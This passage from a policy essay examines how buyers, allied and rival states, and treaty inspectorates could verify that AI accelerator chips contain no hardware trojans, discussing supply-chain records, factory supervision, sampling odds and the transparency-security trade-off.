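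Better records would help against dealers and counterfeiters. In *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the chip-manufacturing trade association SEMI, a speaker from the chip designer AMD proposed using digital signatures to link the design files, the manufacturing records and the finished chip. Independent bodies would then validate the records. The article lists trojan insertion among the attacks this would prevent, but that is true only of trojans added after the designer signs the files, because a designer can sign a file that already contains one.

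A large cloud provider has more leverage, since an order of 100,000 accelerators costs about $3 billion. It can afford to destroy samples, guard its shipments and image the root of trust. Contracts between cloud companies and chip designers are rarely public, so it is hard to know how much of a chip's design these customers already see. NVIDIA has a reason to show them as little as possible, because some of its largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips.

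Designing its own chip may be a cloud provider's best way to learn what the design contains. CST, the council that advises the British government on science and technology, estimates that a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million to design and about $100 million more to manufacture. CSIS's estimate for a leading accelerator was over $500 million, but even that is a sixth of the price of 100,000 accelerators. The provider would then have the code, netlist and layout, and could run every check on them. It would still have to worry about purchased circuit blocks, its own employees and the foundry. Its foreign customers would gain nothing, because they would have to trust the cloud provider instead of NVIDIA.

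### What allied and rival states could establish

Allied governments have national laboratories, and some have leverage over the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only Micron and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI accelerators. The Netherlands or South Korea could hardly cut off these supplies without hurting its own companies, but Washington would have good reason to take a request from either government seriously.

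An ally could ask to take part in an American review. In 2017 NDIA, an American defence-industry association, recommended a new process for approving commercial factories to make selected military chips. A similar review of AI accelerators could let allied experts see the root of trust under a secrecy agreement. Those experts would have to examine the files themselves, because an ally worried that the American government might switch off the chips it uses would learn little from a certificate issued by American officials.

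A rival state such as China has the strongest motive to inspect the chips and the least access to the design. It can get samples and use as many microscopes as it can afford, but NVIDIA is very unlikely to give it the layout. China also has less leverage than it did during the H20 dispute, because NVIDIA no longer expects revenue from there.

The rival state can still search for a trojan by reconstructing the chip's circuits from microscope images. If it finds an off-switch, it has shown that the chip contains an undeclared function. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the chip has no trojan, because the reconstruction may be incomplete or the engineers may have misunderstood a few hundred gates. The rival has no practical way to rule out these errors and prove that the chip is safe.

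A stolen layout would help a foreign state check a chip. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. The state would not have to trust the thief, because it could delayer a chip and see whether the layout matches. But a matching layout could still contain the designer's own trojan, so the state would have to work out what all the circuits do.

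Smuggled chips are a particular risk because a state can guard them once they arrive but cannot know who handled them on the way. An intelligence agency that discovered a smuggling route could put altered chips into it. Even if nobody has tampered with the chips, the state depends on firmware that only the designer can sign. Keeping the chips offline and refusing updates prevents new firmware from adding an off-switch, but does not remove one that was there at delivery.

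### What a treaty inspectorate could establish

An inspectorate's rights would depend on the treaty, and might include access to design files and the power to choose samples at random. It could start with simple work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras without any new chip technology, and argue more generally that physical access can often replace technical mechanisms that are not ready. Cameras and seals would provide good evidence that nobody had swapped or tampered with the chips since the last visit, but would not show what the chips contained when they arrived.

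Confirming what a chip contains would also require access to its designer and foundry. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors at data centres, but only three included inspections of chip factories. They classify factory inspections as a way to keep new chips from escaping the agreement's controls. Looking for trojans is a different task that would require people who can read a chip layout.

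Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, consider how such checks might work from design through manufacturing. They identify the attacks likely to do the most harm, evaluate existing countermeasures and conclude that none is sufficient alone. They recommend several layers of defence, with stricter assurance for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would matter most. Neutral third-party authorities would do the verification, and privacy-preserving data sharing would help them deal with the industry's secrecy.

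Tiers make sense because imaging every component is impractical. On an accelerator, the root of trust would presumably belong in the top tier. But a saboteur who knew the tiers could still stop the machine through a lower-tier component, such as a memory stack or a power controller. Inspectors would therefore have to rank components by the harm that tampering with them could cause, which may be quite different from their declared importance.

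Neutrality would also be hard to achieve. Few people can read an advanced layout, and most of them have worked for companies in the countries under inspection. The authority could use mixed teams and have two laboratories examine each sample independently. The designer could publish a hash of the layout without revealing anything useful about the circuits. Each laboratory would check its layout file against the hash, then confirm that the delayered chips match the layout. Other countries could then rely on the result without seeing the layout, if they trusted at least one of the laboratories.

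### Trade secrets and the risk of exposing weaknesses

A designer has good commercial reasons not to disclose a chip's layout, since a competitor could learn a great deal from it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it appears, because customers would trust a chip more if outsiders had checked it, and because thieves have reportedly taken many of the secrets already. The second point will not persuade NVIDIA, because one competitor with part of an old design is much less of a threat than several with all of the current one.

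Disclosure can also make the chips less secure. An inspector who finds a flaw might report it to the designer or pass it to an intelligence agency at home. A flaw in the circuits could remain useful to that agency for as long as the chips are in service. American companies run the same accelerators that foreigners buy, so the US government would take a real risk by letting Chinese inspectors study them. An open design reduces the agency's advantage because defenders can look for the flaw too, but finding it would not fix chips already in use.

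The openness a state needs to show that it is complying may also make it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and regard it as the central political problem for some AI agreements. Their colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative add that a scheme reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets.

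One compromise would be to publish the root of trust and let inspectors see the rest only in a room on the designer's premises, where they could run their proofs and take away nothing but the results. However, a dishonest designer could rig the computers in the room, and if the inspectors brought their own, an honest designer would worry that those computers were copying the layout. Confidential computing protects data during processing, but as Baker and colleagues point out, it is secure only on hardware that the verifier already has other reasons to trust.

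### Inspection equipment that both sides can trust

Arms-control inspectors face the same difficulty with their instruments. A government that lets a foreign detector near a warhead needs to know that the detector does not record the warhead's design, and the inspectors need to know that their hosts have not rigged it to give a false reading. Baker and colleagues apply both requirements to the network taps and sensors that might monitor a data centre. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design and perhaps develop it together. The host could scan every device, dismantle a random sample and keep the rest off the internet. The inspectors could buy parts from suppliers they trust and use enclosures that reveal tampering.

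The order of these steps matters. Suppose inspectors deliver 20 identical taps. The host picks ten at random to dismantle, and both sides watch over the other ten until staff install them. If the inspectors had hidden a transmitter in five of the 20, the chance that all five escaped dismantling would be

C(15, 10) ÷ C(20, 10) = 3,003 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 1.6 per cent,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* devices from *n*. The host must never be alone with the taps that staff will install, because it could then alter them. If only one tap had a transmitter, it would escape half the time, so the host would also want to limit what any tap can send.

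This works for a cheap device that engineers can fully understand, but much less well for an accelerator with built-in governance logic, which would be both the owner's computer and the inspectors' instrument. The owner has to be sure that it will not leak data or stop working, and the inspectors have to be sure that the owner has not rigged it to give false readings. Giving either side more control over the chip makes the other more suspicious. That is a strong argument for putting governance logic in separate devices, including taps like those Cankaya and colleagues designed to work without a processor that both sides trust.

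Nuclear history gives some reason for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures. States also accepted a good deal of intrusion, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying AI treaties through chips would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed.

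The nuclear record offers less reassurance about finding undeclared chip functions. Baker found only a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, so the evidence that those systems work comes from a small number of cases. An earlier non-proliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system. A check that covers only a chip's declared governance logic would have the same weakness. Intelligence agencies helped inspectors find secret nuclear sites, but satellites cannot detect a few hundred extra gates on a chip.

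Ansari also draws on nuclear inspections to argue that governance hardware needs to show evidence of tampering but need not be tamper-proof. This is a sensible standard for stopping owners from altering their chips, since random inspections could find a broken seal. It does not help with a trojan inserted at the factory, because inserting it does not require breaking a seal.

### Making the chips under joint supervision

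If suspicious states supervised the manufacturing, they would have less to inspect afterwards. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how states could supervise production of the guarantee processor in a FlexHEG. An international body would lock the factory's machines to the agreed design, where feasible, and its representative would have to authorise any change. Staff from each bloc would be on site at all times. The factory would send chips to randomly chosen testing facilities that it did not run, and customers would receive a random selection of the finished devices.

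Inspectors would also take about one device in 1,000 for detailed tests, some of which would include imaging. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 bad devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie treat this as the chance of catching the saboteur, which assumes that inspectors image every sampled device and always recognise the trojan. With the 92.5 per cent detection rate from the 2022 microscope study, the chance falls to about 60 per cent. If the saboteur altered only 100 devices, the sample would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Sampling is a fairly weak check by itself, but the saboteur would also have to get past the locked machines and the staff of several governments.

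Supervising the factory does not help if the design already contains a trojan. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could review an existing design, develop a new one together or combine parts from rival suppliers. They favour requiring designers to justify each choice in detail. As an example of what could go wrong, they cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A reviewer who only checks whether a circuit follows its specification would miss a weakness in the specification itself.

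Two rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then falsify the device's reports alone, and countries outside both blocs could trust the reports as long as the two did not collude. However, either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor produce a wrong output, so each would have a simple way to build in a hidden off-switch. A buyer that fears losing its computing power might prefer a device that raises an alarm but keeps working when the outputs differ.

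The small number of suppliers makes joint supervision more practical. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used for frontier accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for such chips. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a few sites, though many of the most important are in Taiwan, whose participation in a treaty with China would be politically difficult. The supervision would also have to cover the accelerators, because even a perfectly made guarantee processor could sit next to an accelerator with a trojan in its masks.

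### The case for optimism and the case against

Some researchers are optimistic about verification. Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, even if AI training spreads across many small sites and states use AI for secret work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that the main obstacle to hardware governance is adoption, not technical feasibility. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address each problem they identified, although states would first have to build and test much of the technology.

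Sceptics can point out that little of this technology exists. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that development and widespread deployment would take up to eight years, including four for deployment. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries and become harder to supervise. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

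The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are often discussing different things. One scheme that Harack and colleagues consider uses special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both parties have checked. It could work without proof that the accelerators were free of trojans. The claim in *The Open-Weight Paradox* is harder to defend, since it concerns governance modules that manufacturers would build into the chips, where Baker and colleagues found the worst security problems. Funding levels suggest that the five years of serious effort had hardly begun by 2025. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

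A more fundamental objection is that a rival state would sooner build its own chips than try to verify American ones. China is already investing heavily in domestic designers, and a state that controls both the design and the factory does not need NVIDIA's files. China would therefore probably have little interest in inspecting American accelerators if its own were good enough, but they may not be for some time. CST puts the cost of an advanced factory at about $20 billion, and ASML is not allowed to sell China the lithography machines it would need. Until then, a Chinese laboratory may have to use slower domestic chips if it wants ones it can verify.

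A rival that built its own chips would still face verification under a treaty. The United States would want to know what the Chinese chips contained, and China would have to decide how much of their design to disclose. Each government would be in the position NVIDIA's foreign customers are in now. This might make a bargain easier, because both would have secrets to protect and something to gain from common rules on inspection.

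### Enough confidence to buy and enough for a treaty

A buyer can treat a possible trojan as an expected financial loss. If a company believes there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will use a hidden off-switch, and that the resulting loss would be twice the price of the chips, its expected loss is 2 per cent of the price. A faster chip could easily be worth that much more. The company can reduce the expected loss by buying from two suppliers. A military laboratory would put the loss much higher, but it can isolate its machines. For many buyers, attestation, a guarded supply chain and a standard product are probably enough, even though they do not show that the chip has no trojan.

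A treaty needs stronger evidence, partly because a state that stops a training run while its rival secretly continues may never catch up. The owner's incentives also differ. A company that buys a chip wants to find any trojan in it and will report strange behaviour. Under a treaty, the owner may want the trojan, for example because it makes a usage meter undercount, and may even have asked the designer to add it. In that case, inspectors cannot rely on the owner's tests, the designer's reference values or the foundry's records.

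No single check of the chip is likely to be good enough for that, but a treaty can combine several. If three independent checks each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: mechanisms on the chip, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. On-chip mechanisms could therefore help verify a treaty even if they were not reliable enough alone. The calculation fails if one trojan can defeat several layers at once, so the taps and sensors should not use chips from the suppliers under suspicion.

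The people involved may be the best source of evidence about a hidden trojan. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Inspectors could interview those employees and protect any who came forward. A trojan that the designer included from the start would be harder to discover this way, because nobody would have to change an approved mask.
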